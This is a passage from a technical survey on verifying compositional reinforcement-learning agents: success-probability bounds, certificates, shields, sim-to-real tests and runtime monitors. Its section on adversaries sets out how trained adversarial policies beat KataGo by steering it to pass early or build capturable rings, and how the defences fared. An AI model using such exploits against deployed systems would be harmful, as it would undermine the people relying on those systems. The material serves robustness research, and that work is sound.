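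Each analysis had eight hours of simulation. The baseline in each study doesn't use the sensor guarantees to skip scenes. The bounds hold with 99.8% confidence for the car and 99.9% for the drone. The run counts leave out rejected samples.

| Study | Simulated runs | Failures | Scenes counted without simulation | Proved success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, baseline | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
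| Braking, with guarantees | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone, baseline | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with guarantees | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

Vin and colleagues conclude that their method gives stronger guarantees than testing the system as a whole with the same amount of computation. For the braking system, 15 minutes of simulation with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. For the drone, four hours gave a bound of 99.64%, slightly better than the baseline gave in eight hours.

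In the drone study, all of the gain comes from the scenes that ScenicProver counted without simulation. The simulated runs alone would have given 99.60%, almost the same as the baseline. Proving that 53% of scenes are safe lowers the bound on the failure probability to 47% of its former value, from 0.39% to about 0.19%.

That gain depends on the assumed guarantees never failing. If the two sensor guarantees and the limit on wind drift each fail in 0.1% of the scenes they cover, the bound drops by up to 0.16 percentage points, to about 99.65%, and most of the gain disappears.

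The braking result is harder to interpret. Both analyses concern the same car in the same mix of scenes, so better evidence should bring the bound closer to the estimated success rate without changing the estimate. But the estimated probability of measuring the distance accurately rose from 93.9% to 96.4%, far more than chance would explain. That increase accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained, and a smaller margin of error accounts for the other half point or so.

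If the sensors never failed in the guaranteed scenes, the baseline's overall failure rate of 6.1% would imply a rate of about 9.4% in the other scenes. Vin and colleagues' simulations of those scenes found 5.4%. The simulated sensors may not always meet the guarantees that the analysis assumes, or the two sets of simulations may have differed in some other way. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the drone study is better evidence for the method.

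The eight hours also don't include the work on the proofs. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false proof pass.

Neither study tests a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The car has a conventional speed controller, and a safety filter overrides it when the car in front is too close. The camera is simulated by adding small random errors to the true distance. The same method would work for a monolithic policy if engineers could prove that the policy succeeds in some of the scenes. Separate parts make such a proof easier, because a median filter is much simpler to reason about than a network that turns camera images directly into braking.

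## How can the components themselves be verified?

Neary and colleagues' theorem requires a success probability that holds from every entry state of a component, which tests can't establish when position and speed are continuous. Several groups have looked for stronger evidence, using methods that differ mainly in how much engineers must know about the environment.

### A small model of each room

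In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) assume that engineers supply a map of the rooms and a simulator, but no transition probabilities. In a warehouse, for example, engineers can easily draw the floor plan but would find it hard to model the forklifts and workers. For each direction in which the robot may leave a room, Delgrange and colleagues train a policy to leave that way without a collision.

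Each policy is trained together with a latent model, a small, finite MDP that imitates the room. An encoder network maps every real state, such as a camera image, to a latent state, and the policy receives only that latent state. Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the model's predictions of the next latent state. Because the latent model is finite, a program can compute exactly how well the policy performs in it.

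That result is useful only if the model resembles the room. Delgrange and colleagues measure the mismatch by the transition loss L. For each step, they compare the model's probabilities for the next latent state with the true ones. The difference is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, and L is its average over the states the policy visits. They prove that

|V(room) − V(latent model)| ≤ L × (average run length) / (1 − γ)

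V is the policy's discounted value from the start of a run, and γ is the discount factor. Discounting can only lower the value, so V(room) is a lower bound on the success probability. If the policy's value in the latent model is 0.97 and the right-hand side is 0.01, the policy succeeds in the real room with probability at least 0.96.

The true transition probabilities are unknown, so L has to be estimated from simulation. After each step, the program records the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that came next. One minus the average of these probabilities is an upper bound on L, apart from sampling error. The method's PAC guarantee is that, with about 15,000 sampled transitions, L is at most this estimate plus 0.01 with 95% confidence.

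### Bounds too loose to use

In the experiments, the bounds on L were between 0.48 and 0.78 for a grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 for the video game Doom. The discount factor was 0.99, so the theorem multiplies L by 100 and then by the average run length. Even for the best of these policies, the resulting bound on the difference between two values is above 30. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can never exceed 1, and the theorem, though correct, gives no information about the success probability here.

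Lowering the bound to 0.01 for runs that average 100 steps would require L to be at most one in a million. Confirming this would take about 1.5 trillion transitions, according to the same formula.

Some of the apparent mismatch comes from the way the program estimates L. Suppose an obstacle moves left or right with equal probability, and the latent model predicts this perfectly. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gives a probability of 0.5 to whichever move occurs. The reported figures therefore don't prove that the latent models are bad, but more sampling won't make the bound useful where obstacles move at random.

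Discounting would make a requirement of 0.95 impossible to meet even with a perfect latent model, because a flawless six-step run already has a value of only 0.941.

### A planner for the whole map

The planner chooses the exit from each room using a model whose states record only which room the robot is in and where it entered, so the model's size doesn't depend on the size of the rooms. The states include the entrance because a policy that is safe from one door may hit an obstacle from another. The probability of getting through a room is the policy's discounted value in the latent model. Multiplying these values along a route gives the right discount for the whole route. With a discount of 0.99 per step, leaving two rooms after three steps each gives 0.99³ × 0.99³ = 0.99⁶.

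Neary and colleagues multiply minimums over entry states, whereas Delgrange and colleagues use averages over the states in which the robot is likely to enter. These averages depend on the planner and on the policies in the other rooms, so they can differ from those in training. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the rooms' guarantees still carry over to the whole map if training covers all the states the complete system will visit, although the rooms' losses are then multiplied by a constant.

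The constant can be enormous. An earlier version of the work, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), defines it as the largest ratio between an entry state's probability in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 1,000 states, the constant is about 10⁴¹.

### Nine rooms with moving adversaries

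The grid-world study has nine rooms of 20 by 20 cells and 11 adversaries that move between them. Some adversaries follow the walls, some chase the agent and some move at random. For comparison, Delgrange and colleagues trained a single deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action, on the whole grid. They added recent improvements to the algorithm and an extra reward for getting closer to the goal. They also gave the DQN agent three lives instead of one and a time limit five times as long as in the training rooms, but it still didn't learn to reach the goal.

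The decomposed system needed only four policies, one for each direction, because the rooms are similar enough to share them. Training a separate one for every room and direction would have required 36 policies. Delgrange and colleagues then reused the four policies, without retraining, in larger grids. They did the same in Doom, where they increased the number of adversaries. The table shows some of the results.

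| Environment | Adversaries | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
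| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, where the policies receive images, the predictions are within 0.02 of the measured values. Delgrange and colleagues also call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations, but with three lives the predicted value is more than 40 times the measured one. Such an overestimate is dangerous because it makes the system look better than it is.

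None of the systems comes near a success rate of 0.95. The comparison with the DQN agent is evidence about learning, not about verification.

### A certificate for every step of the task

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) assumes much more about the environment but obtains actual lower bounds on the probability of success. Its algorithm, CLAPS, requires the equations of motion, the probability distribution of the disturbances, and a bounded state space. For each component, CLAPS trains a policy together with a reach-avoid supermartingale, a certificate that proves a success probability using conditions that only need to be checked for a single step from each state.

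The engineers describe the task in a formal language as a combination of steps and alternatives. CLAPS turns the description into a graph without loops. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another while avoiding unsafe states. Each edge's certificate gives a probability bound p that holds from every state in the edge's starting region, which is necessary for multiplying the probabilities.

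The bound B for the starting region is 1. For every other region v,

B(v) = max p(u, v) × B(u), over all edges from a region u to v

CLAPS works through the regions in order, so it computes B(u) before it considers the edges that leave u. For each edge, it searches for the highest probability it can certify. If B(u) is below the required probability, CLAPS skips every edge that leaves u, because multiplying by another probability can't raise the bound. If B for the target meets the required probability, following the best edges back to the start gives the sequence of policies to run.

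Multiplication makes weak bounds costly, so Žikelić and colleagues also improved the bound from a certificate. The original bound is 1 − 1/β, where β is the certificate's minimum value in unsafe states. The new one is

1 − rᴺ/β

Here r is the factor by which the certificate's expected value shrinks at each step, and N is a number of steps within which the robot certainly can't reach an unsafe state. By the time a failure is possible, the expected value has shrunk to rᴺ.

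In the paper's numerical example, with r = 0.99 and β = 100, the bound on the success probability rises from 0.99 to almost 0.999. This example is too favourable for the paper's own test environment, because it assumes that the certificate rises by at most 5 per unit of distance. Getting from 1 to 100 then takes almost 20 units, but the floor measures only 3 by 3. N cannot exceed the number of steps in which the robot could physically hit a wall. If the robot could do so in ten steps and r is 0.99, the bound on the failure probability falls by less than 10%.

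### Three policies against one

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a task in which a robot has to get from the bottom left room of a nine-room floor to the top right one without touching a wall. The robot has two state variables, its horizontal and vertical position, and random noise disturbs every step.

They first tried to train and certify one policy for the whole task. The policy occasionally hit a wall, and the search for a certificate ran out of time. CLAPS then divided the task into trips between the centres of rooms, with up to four hours for each. It certified nine of these trips, with success probabilities from 57.7% to 75.1%. It couldn't verify the simplest route, through the bottom right room, but found another with three policies:

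0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.33

This is the most direct comparison between certifying components and certifying one policy for the same task. The components have a proved bound of 33%, while the single policy has none. The single policy also performed worse, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the difficulty of the proof.

A bound of 33% is also much too low to be useful. Each of the three policies would need a bound of about 98.3% for the system to reach 95%. With a 95% requirement, CLAPS would have failed after the trips from the first room. The true success probability is probably much higher than 33%, since the simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues show never hit a wall.

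Better certificates could narrow this gap, because the rule for combining the bounds doesn't depend on how engineers obtain them. For example, engineers could try the logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues on each edge.

### Any track built from five kinds of segment

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) verified a neural controller for a small simulated racing car. The car measures its distance from the walls with laser beams and must get round a track without crashing. The track may contain straight segments and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees, and the controller doesn't know the layout in advance.

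Each kind of segment has a pre-region, which contains the states in which the car may enter it, and a post-region for the states in which it may leave. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
- Every state in a post-region is also in the pre-region of whatever segment comes next.

A car that starts in a segment's pre-region therefore reaches the end of that segment safely, which puts it in the pre-region of the next one. The same argument applies to each later segment, however many the track has. Ten segments of five kinds can form almost ten million different sequences, but the engineers only have to check the five kinds and the transitions between them.

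Straight segments can have any length above a minimum, so they need a similar argument. Ivanov and colleagues find a set of car states, defined by position across the track, heading and speed. They prove that the car enters this set and that, from any state in it, the car safely returns to the set further along the track.

The guarantee is deterministic. The model has no random disturbances, so the proof covers every run from the starting region, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the track gets longer. A probabilistic bound of 0.99 per segment would fall to 0.37 over 100 segments. But the proof doesn't cover noise in the laser measurements or a car that handles differently from the model.

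### How the car stays inside its regions

The pre-region is small. The car has to enter each segment at 2.4 metres per second, within an 8-centimetre strip in the middle of a track 1.5 metres wide, and its heading can vary by only about a third of a degree. A program proposed these regions from simulated runs. It enlarged a region when a run ended outside it and rejected a region if it contained a state that led to a crash.

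The controller consists of several networks. Some use laser measurements to classify the segment the car is in, and the result determines which network steers. These classifications can be wrong, for instance when a sharp turn looks like a straight segment because the corner is beyond the sensor's 5-metre range. Neary and colleagues assume that an outside mechanism detects when a component has finished, whereas Ivanov and colleagues include these classification errors in their proof.

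The check for each segment therefore covers the complete controller, not just one steering network, so the same regions could be used for a single end-to-end network if its runs stayed within them.

Separate networks helped with training. Ivanov and colleagues needed only two steering networks, one for each turn angle, because they mirrored the inputs for left turns and used the 90-degree network on straight segments. They also trained single networks on one complete track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but none completed a lap safely. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. The controller with separate networks passed verification only after three or four attempts with different rewards.

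Ivanov and colleagues divided the pre-region for each of the four turns into 1,000 boxes, and the average check took between 6 and 12 hours, depending on the turn. The checks took about 36,500 hours in total, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each used one core. The networks accounted for only about 5% of the time. Most of the rest went into tracking the car's motion and the many cases of which laser beam hits which wall.

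A small delay in the controller made most of these checks necessary. The controller acts ten times per second, so the car may travel up to 24 centimetres into a segment before the controller can react. When Ivanov and colleagues left this delay out, 20 boxes per turn were enough, and the total fell to about 210 hours. The proof also uses only 21 laser beams, compared with 1,081 in the full sensor, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of beams.

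### Components that run at the same time

The subtasks in the labyrinth and on the racetrack follow one another, but the lights at neighbouring road junctions operate at the same time and affect each other's traffic. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate controller for each such component. Each controller must meet its own requirement on the assumption that its neighbours behave acceptably.

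This reasoning can easily become circular. If every junction is guaranteed to avoid congestion only as long as its neighbours do, all of them can be congested without violating any guarantee. Reasoning one step at a time avoids this. All the junctions start uncongested, and each one stays uncongested for the next step if its neighbours are uncongested now, so they all stay uncongested. Kazemi and colleagues extend this idea to other requirements that a finite automaton can track, including reaching a goal.

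Each controller learns by playing a game against an opponent that chooses the worst behaviour the assumption allows from the controller's neighbours. The controller has access to the neighbours' progress on their own requirements, but not to their exact states. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the success probabilities from these games can be combined into a lower bound for the whole system. Each controller has a much smaller problem to solve than a central controller would, and identical components need training only once.

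The bound is pessimistic because it assumes adversarial neighbours, and real ones usually aren't. The theory covers finite models, and the learning algorithm reaches the exact local probabilities only in the limit of infinite training, so any actual training run produces estimates. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) applies a similar approach to continuous states and tasks with a deadline. Engineers don't need the equations of motion, but they must know limits on how strongly a component responds to changes in its own state and in its neighbours' behaviour.

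Klukas and Neary avoid the circularity by letting only one contract run at a time while the other agents wait. They also automate part of the decomposition. Their method takes a diagram of the team's task and builds a small automaton for each event, such as pressing a plate. The automaton records whether the event may be needed later, is possible now or is no longer needed. They prove that these automata together reproduce the original diagram. Certificates could supply the minimum success probabilities that the contracts require.

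Certificates usually require a model, and recent work tries to relax this requirement. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an equation for a lower bound on the success probability, in a form that suits learning from a black-box environment. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains one certificate network for a series of related tasks, using examples of successful and failed runs. But a network fitted to samples is only a candidate certificate, and checking it still requires a model.

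### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that monitors a policy and blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. It can prevent accidents even during training, when the policy is still bad. Engineers need a model of which actions are dangerous, but they don't have to analyse the policy's neural network, because the shield works whatever the network outputs.

A shield guarantees safety, but the task requirement also includes reaching the goal. Suppose a component crosses the lava room with probability 0.99 by taking a narrow path beside the lava. If a shield forbids every square next to the lava, the robot may wait at the start of the path until its time runs out, which keeps it safe but reduces its success probability to 0. Delgrange and colleagues describe this kind of interference as the main limitation of shields in decomposed systems, since it can invalidate the trained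 policy's guarantees. Engineers therefore have to verify or test the policy and the shield together.

On a slippery floor, every action may carry some risk. A shield can then only limit the probability of an accident, and a small probability at each step adds up over a long run.

Some designs switch to a backup controller when the network outputs a dangerous action. Ivanov and colleagues point out that engineers have to supply this controller, which may be difficult for tasks with many state variables. More recently, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) extends shields to teams of agents, and *RECREG* (2026) extends them to safety rules that depend on earlier events. A shield can monitor a monolithic policy as well as it can a decomposed one.

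### What each method has achieved

The table compares the methods that give a guarantee for a complete task. None of these studies proved a success probability of 0.95 for a sequence of learned components with random disturbances.

| Method | What the engineers must know | Guarantee | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent models (Delgrange and colleagues) | Map and simulator | PAC bound on the error of the predicted value, too loose to use in the experiments | Up to 49 grid rooms; 8 Doom rooms with images |
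| CLAPS (Žikelić and colleagues) | Equations of motion and distribution of the noise | Proved lower bound on the success probability, 33% in the experiment | 2 state variables, 3 policies in sequence |
| Pre- and post-regions (Ivanov and colleagues) | Exact model of the car, sensor and track segments | Proof that every modelled run is safe and completes each segment | 4 state variables, 21 laser beams, tracks of any length |
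| Assume-guarantee learning (Kazemi and colleagues) | Simulator for each component and the neighbours' requirements | Lower bound for the whole system, if the local probabilities are correct | Finite models, such as a network of nine junctions |

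## Do the guarantees hold when the environment changes or an adversary acts?

Every guarantee applies to a particular environment. A proof assumes the modelled physics, and a test assumes that the robot will later work in similar conditions. If the floor gets wetter or someone tries to make the robot fail, the success probability can drop even though the policy hasn't changed.

### A small error at every step

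Suppose a policy succeeds with probability P in the model and P′ in the real environment. In each state, the model and the real environment may have different probability distributions over the next state. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. For example, if the chance of slipping on a floor is 10.1% instead of 10%, the distance is at most 0.001. Let η be the largest such distance over all states.

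Now imagine one robot in each environment, with the random events matched as closely as possible. While both robots are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. The chance that they separate at some point in T steps is therefore at most

1 − (1 − η)ᵀ ≤ Tη

If they never separate, they both succeed or both fail. So

P′ ≥ P − Tη

With η = 0.001 and T = 100, a proved success probability of 0.95 guarantees only 0.85 in the real environment. If each step carries an extra 0.1% risk of falling into the lava, the success probability drops to 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, which is nearly as low as the guarantee allows.

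Engineers who have proved a success probability of 0.99 need η to be at most 0.0004 to keep that probability at 0.95 or higher over 100 steps. Measuring an environment that precisely is hard, because ruling out a single unmodelled accident of probability 0.0004 at 95% confidence takes about 7,500 accident-free observations of the same step. No such bound exists over an unlimited horizon, because even a tiny risk per step can make failure certain.

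For discounted rewards, the corresponding result is Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma (2002). The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states the policy visits, so the model has to be accurate only in those states. The same is true with a deadline. If the model is wrong about only one room, and the robot spends at most 20 steps there, the loss is at most 20η.

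*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the usual proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. The bound Tη has the same flaw. With η = 0.001 and T = 2,000 steps, it allows a loss of 2, while 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ allows 0.86. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how engineers train the simulator, rather than from a tighter analysis of its errors.

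### Guarantees for many environments at once

Engineers who don't trust a single model can require the policy to succeed in every environment in a set 𝓜:

min P(◇≤T G | M′, π, s₀) ≥ 1 − δ, over all M′ in 𝓜

An interval MDP is one way to describe such a set. The guarantee then holds for any change that stays inside the set, but the agent gives up some performance. Suppose a path beside the lava takes ten steps, and the robot falls in with probability p at each step. A detour succeeds with probability 0.96 on any floor. If p is 0.1%, the path is better, with a success probability of 0.99. But if engineers know only that p is between 0.1% and 1%, they can guarantee just 0.904 on the path, so they have to choose the detour. If p is in fact 0.1%, that choice lowers the probability of success by three percentage points.

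A larger set is also harder to verify. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) describe this trade-off for neural controllers in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They started with simple models that a verifier could handle, then widened them step by step for as long as verification worked.

If the set of models comes from data, engineers need a lot of data to make it small. Safe policy improvement methods keep every model that is consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that these methods require extensive data and don't scale to general state spaces. Even a large set gives no protection against a change that its designers didn't think of.

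### A robot on gravel

*A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* describes how Neary and colleagues moved their framework from simulation to a real robot, a four-wheeled Warthog. The robot had to drive around a building to a goal with probability at least 0.95. The designers defined ten components, which together allowed it to pass the building on either side. Each component could start within 3 metres of a chosen point and had to finish within 1 metre of the next one, facing roughly the right way.

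The researchers used two simulators. The low-fidelity one modelled the robot's motion, but always gave the robot its exact position. It ran fast enough for training, and each component trained for a million steps. The high-fidelity simulator ran the robot's complete software, with noisy position estimates and delays between the sensors, the policy and the wheels. It was too slow for training, so the researchers used it only for testing.

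They first ran each component 100 times in the low-fidelity simulator. The six components on the original route had success rates of 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.97, which multiply to 0.856. The fifth was below its requirement of 0.95. After more training it succeeded every time, and the product rose to 0.951. (The published requirements themselves multiply to only 0.903, so meeting them exactly would not have been enough.)

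The researchers then put a barricade in the robot's path and added it to the low-fidelity simulator. The success rate of the third component fell to 0 and stayed there despite further training. The optimisation switched to the other side of the building, which required four new components and two existing ones.

| Plan | Low-fidelity prediction | High-fidelity simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
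| Original route | 0.951 | Five successful runs | Four successful runs |
| Other side of the building | At least 0.95 | Five successes in five runs | Failed |
| Other side, with gentler turns | Not reported | Not reported | "Consistently completes" the task |

On the new route, one component never turned the real robot to the required heading. Neary and colleagues suspect that the simulators inaccurately modeled how the robot turns on loose gravel. They relaxed the heading requirements at the start and finish of this component. That also changed where the previous component had to finish and where the next one had to start, so they retrained all three and left the other components unchanged.

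The bound Tη would not have helped here because the simulated and real turns differed too much on gravel. The high-fidelity simulator predicted the first route very well but did not reveal the problem on the second. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot. At 95% confidence, four successes in four runs show only that the success probability is at least 47%, so the study demonstrates how to find and repair a fault but does not establish a guarantee of 0.95 on hardware.

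### An opponent who chooses the situation

Unlike a change in terrain, such as gravel, an opponent can target the robot's weaknesses. A policy that fails in only one of 1,000 equally common situations succeeds 99.9% of the time on average, but it never succeeds against an opponent who can always bring about that situation.

If the opponent's strategy is fixed, it is part of the environment, and a test against it is valid for that opponent. A guarantee against every opponent requires the policy's minimum success probability over all opponent strategies. In a small finite game, a program can compute this minimum, because once the policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP in which the aim is to make the policy fail. In a large game, researchers can only train an opponent and measure how often it wins. If it wins 70% of the time, the policy's worst-case success probability is at most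 30%, but it could be lower because a better opponent might exist.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits" per move.

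The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a fixed rule about passing and trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program, it still won 72% of games at ten million visits.

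The adversary loses to amateur Go players and beats KataGo only by steering it into positions that it misjudges and that were rare in its training. Testing against ordinary strong players, however extensive, would not have revealed how often KataGo loses to this adversary. A valid statistical test also requires a frozen policy, which gives an attacker a fixed target to practise on.

Newer experiments with other games had similar results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for a digital card game and finds that two closely matched ones differ by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each result comes from a single training run. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an exploiter won 91% to 96% of games against agents trained by playing against themselves, and still won 94% against agents trained against a league of varied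 opponents.

### Defending KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was to replace the convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

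| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, different adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defended programs played at least as well as top human players at these settings. The adversary in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others used variants of the ring.

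The defences had some effect. The arms race produced a program that nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding a new attack usually took little as well. The adversary with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computation used to produce the defended program.

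The weakness remains in 2026. In Go Magic's March interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator calls the problem "still unsolved" as a matter of fundamental research. Wu says that with the added training positions, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but that rings and surrounding groups can combine in too many ways for training to cover them all.

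Changing the network may help more than the 2024 results suggest. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' adversary, this reduced the measured chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But recorded games are a fixed attack, which is easier to resist than one that adapts to the new network. KataGo's training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The project's announcements describe them as stronger and more efficient, but give no results against adversaries.

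This record covers one game and one family of training methods, so it doesn't prove that robust agents are impossible. Tseng and colleagues point to methods that have worked well in poker and the board game Stratego. These methods aim for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Still, Go has fixed rules, a limited choice of moves and programs far better than any human, and a physical robot has none of these advantages.

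### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Engineers who can't rule out a change in the environment can try to detect it. Ruchkin and colleagues start from a proof with explicit assumptions, for instance that the sensor noise is below some limit and that the vehicle responds to steering as modelled. For each assumption, they build a monitor that uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. They combine these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies. In the simplest case they multiply the estimates, so 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.855.

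The product is accurate only if the assumptions hold or fail independently, given the observations. The monitors must also be calibrated, so that an assumption with an estimate of 0.9 holds about 90% of the time. In experiments with a simulated car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

For an alarm to be useful, broken assumptions must also tend to lead to accidents. Ruchkin and colleagues measure this with two upper bounds on the probability that a run is safe anyway: e₁ for real runs that the model doesn't cover, and e₂ for modelled runs that break the proof's assumptions. They prove that a run outside the verified conditions is safe with probability at most e₁ + e₂. If a proof assumes noiseless sensors, e₂ is large because most noisy runs are safe, and the monitor raises the alarm almost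 constantly.

An alarm doesn't restore the original guarantee. It allows the system to switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help, and the result depends on how well that works. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.99 when its assumptions hold and always fails when they don't, which happens in 10% of runs. Its overall success probability is 0.891. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs in time, and a backup controller completes the task in 80% of those, the total rises to

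0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.963

If the monitor also hands over to the backup controller in 10% of the good runs, the total success probability drops to 0.946, just below a requirement of 0.95. If the backup can only stop the robot safely, it prevents accidents but leaves the task unfinished, so it can't raise the success probability.

These figures depend on how often assumptions fail and how reliably the monitor detects the failures, and both can change with the environment. An adversary may also act without violating any monitored assumption, as in the attacks on KataGo, which used only legal moves.

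Delgrange proposes recalculating the guarantee while the agent runs. In a warehouse, the agent would keep estimating how accurate its model is in each area. A shortcut it had rarely used would count as uncertified until the agent had more data about it, even if the model predicted no forklifts there. If a corridor were blocked, a language model would write a new model of the warehouse for a verifier to check. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange offers no experiments with the complete system.

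### Do separate components help?

Splitting an agent into components does little to reduce the loss from an error that affects every step. Suppose five components each run for 20 steps and have a proved success probability of 0.99. With a per-step error of η = 0.001, each component's bound falls to 0.97, and their product falls from 0.951 to 0.859. For a monolithic agent with a proved probability of 0.951 over 100 steps, the bound falls to 0.851. Rain, a worn tyre or a miscalibrated camera can affect all the components at once. The theorem for combining components still holds, but the probabilities used in it are out of date.

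Components make the repair easier if the change is confined to one place. The evidence is the Warthog study, where the new route reused two of its six components after the barricade, and three of the six needed no retraining after the failure on gravel. This is a single case without a monolithic agent for comparison, and people did part of the work by adding the barricade to the simulator and choosing the new headings by hand.

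Components also provide natural places for checks. At each hand-over, a program can compare the robot's position, speed and heading with the next component's entry conditions, and a component that exceeds its time limit shows where something went wrong. A system could probably use these checks to change its route before entering a room whose assumptions no longer hold. But entry conditions describe only the robot's state, so the Warthog could start a turn from the right place and still fail on the gravel. The system would also need environment monitors, which a monolithic agent could use too.

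An adversary can also target the hand-overs between components. If engineers rely on a component's average success rate, an adversary can nudge the robot towards the entry state where that component is least likely to succeed. This attack can't break the guarantee if they use the minimum success rate across entry states, as the theorem requires. An adversary can still break it by pushing the robot outside the entry conditions or by fooling the mechanism that detects when a component has finished. These points follow from the theorem's conditions, not from experiments with attacks on decomposed agents.

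The theorem could cover an adversary if each component's bound held for everything the adversary might do, whatever had happened in earlier rooms. The proof by induction would then still work. Kazemi and colleagues obtain such bounds for finite models by training each component against the worst behaviour its neighbours are allowed. For larger components, engineers would again have to train opponents and hope they had found the worst one. Each contest would be shorter than the whole task but could still leave room for an exploit, since the shortest one against KataGo takes only a few moves.

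## What does decomposition cost, and what do builders of real systems do?

A decomposed agent can only take routes through the hand-over states its engineers chose, and the best route may not pass through them. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of a slip that ends the run. The direct path to the goal takes 45 steps, but the path through the hand-over states takes 60. The best monolithic policy then succeeds with probability 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 0.956, and the best decomposed agent with probability 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.942. Given a requirement of 0.95, Neary and colleagues' optimisation would correctly show that no combination of the components meets the requirement, but it wouldn't show that a single policy could.

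### The nearest door

Separately trained components may not find the best route, even among those the hand-over states allow. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls a policy hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the decomposition earns more reward, and recursively optimal if each component is the best one for its own subtask, given the lower-level components it uses. Recursive optimality is weaker, but it lets engineers train a component without knowing where the system will use it, which makes the component easier to reuse.

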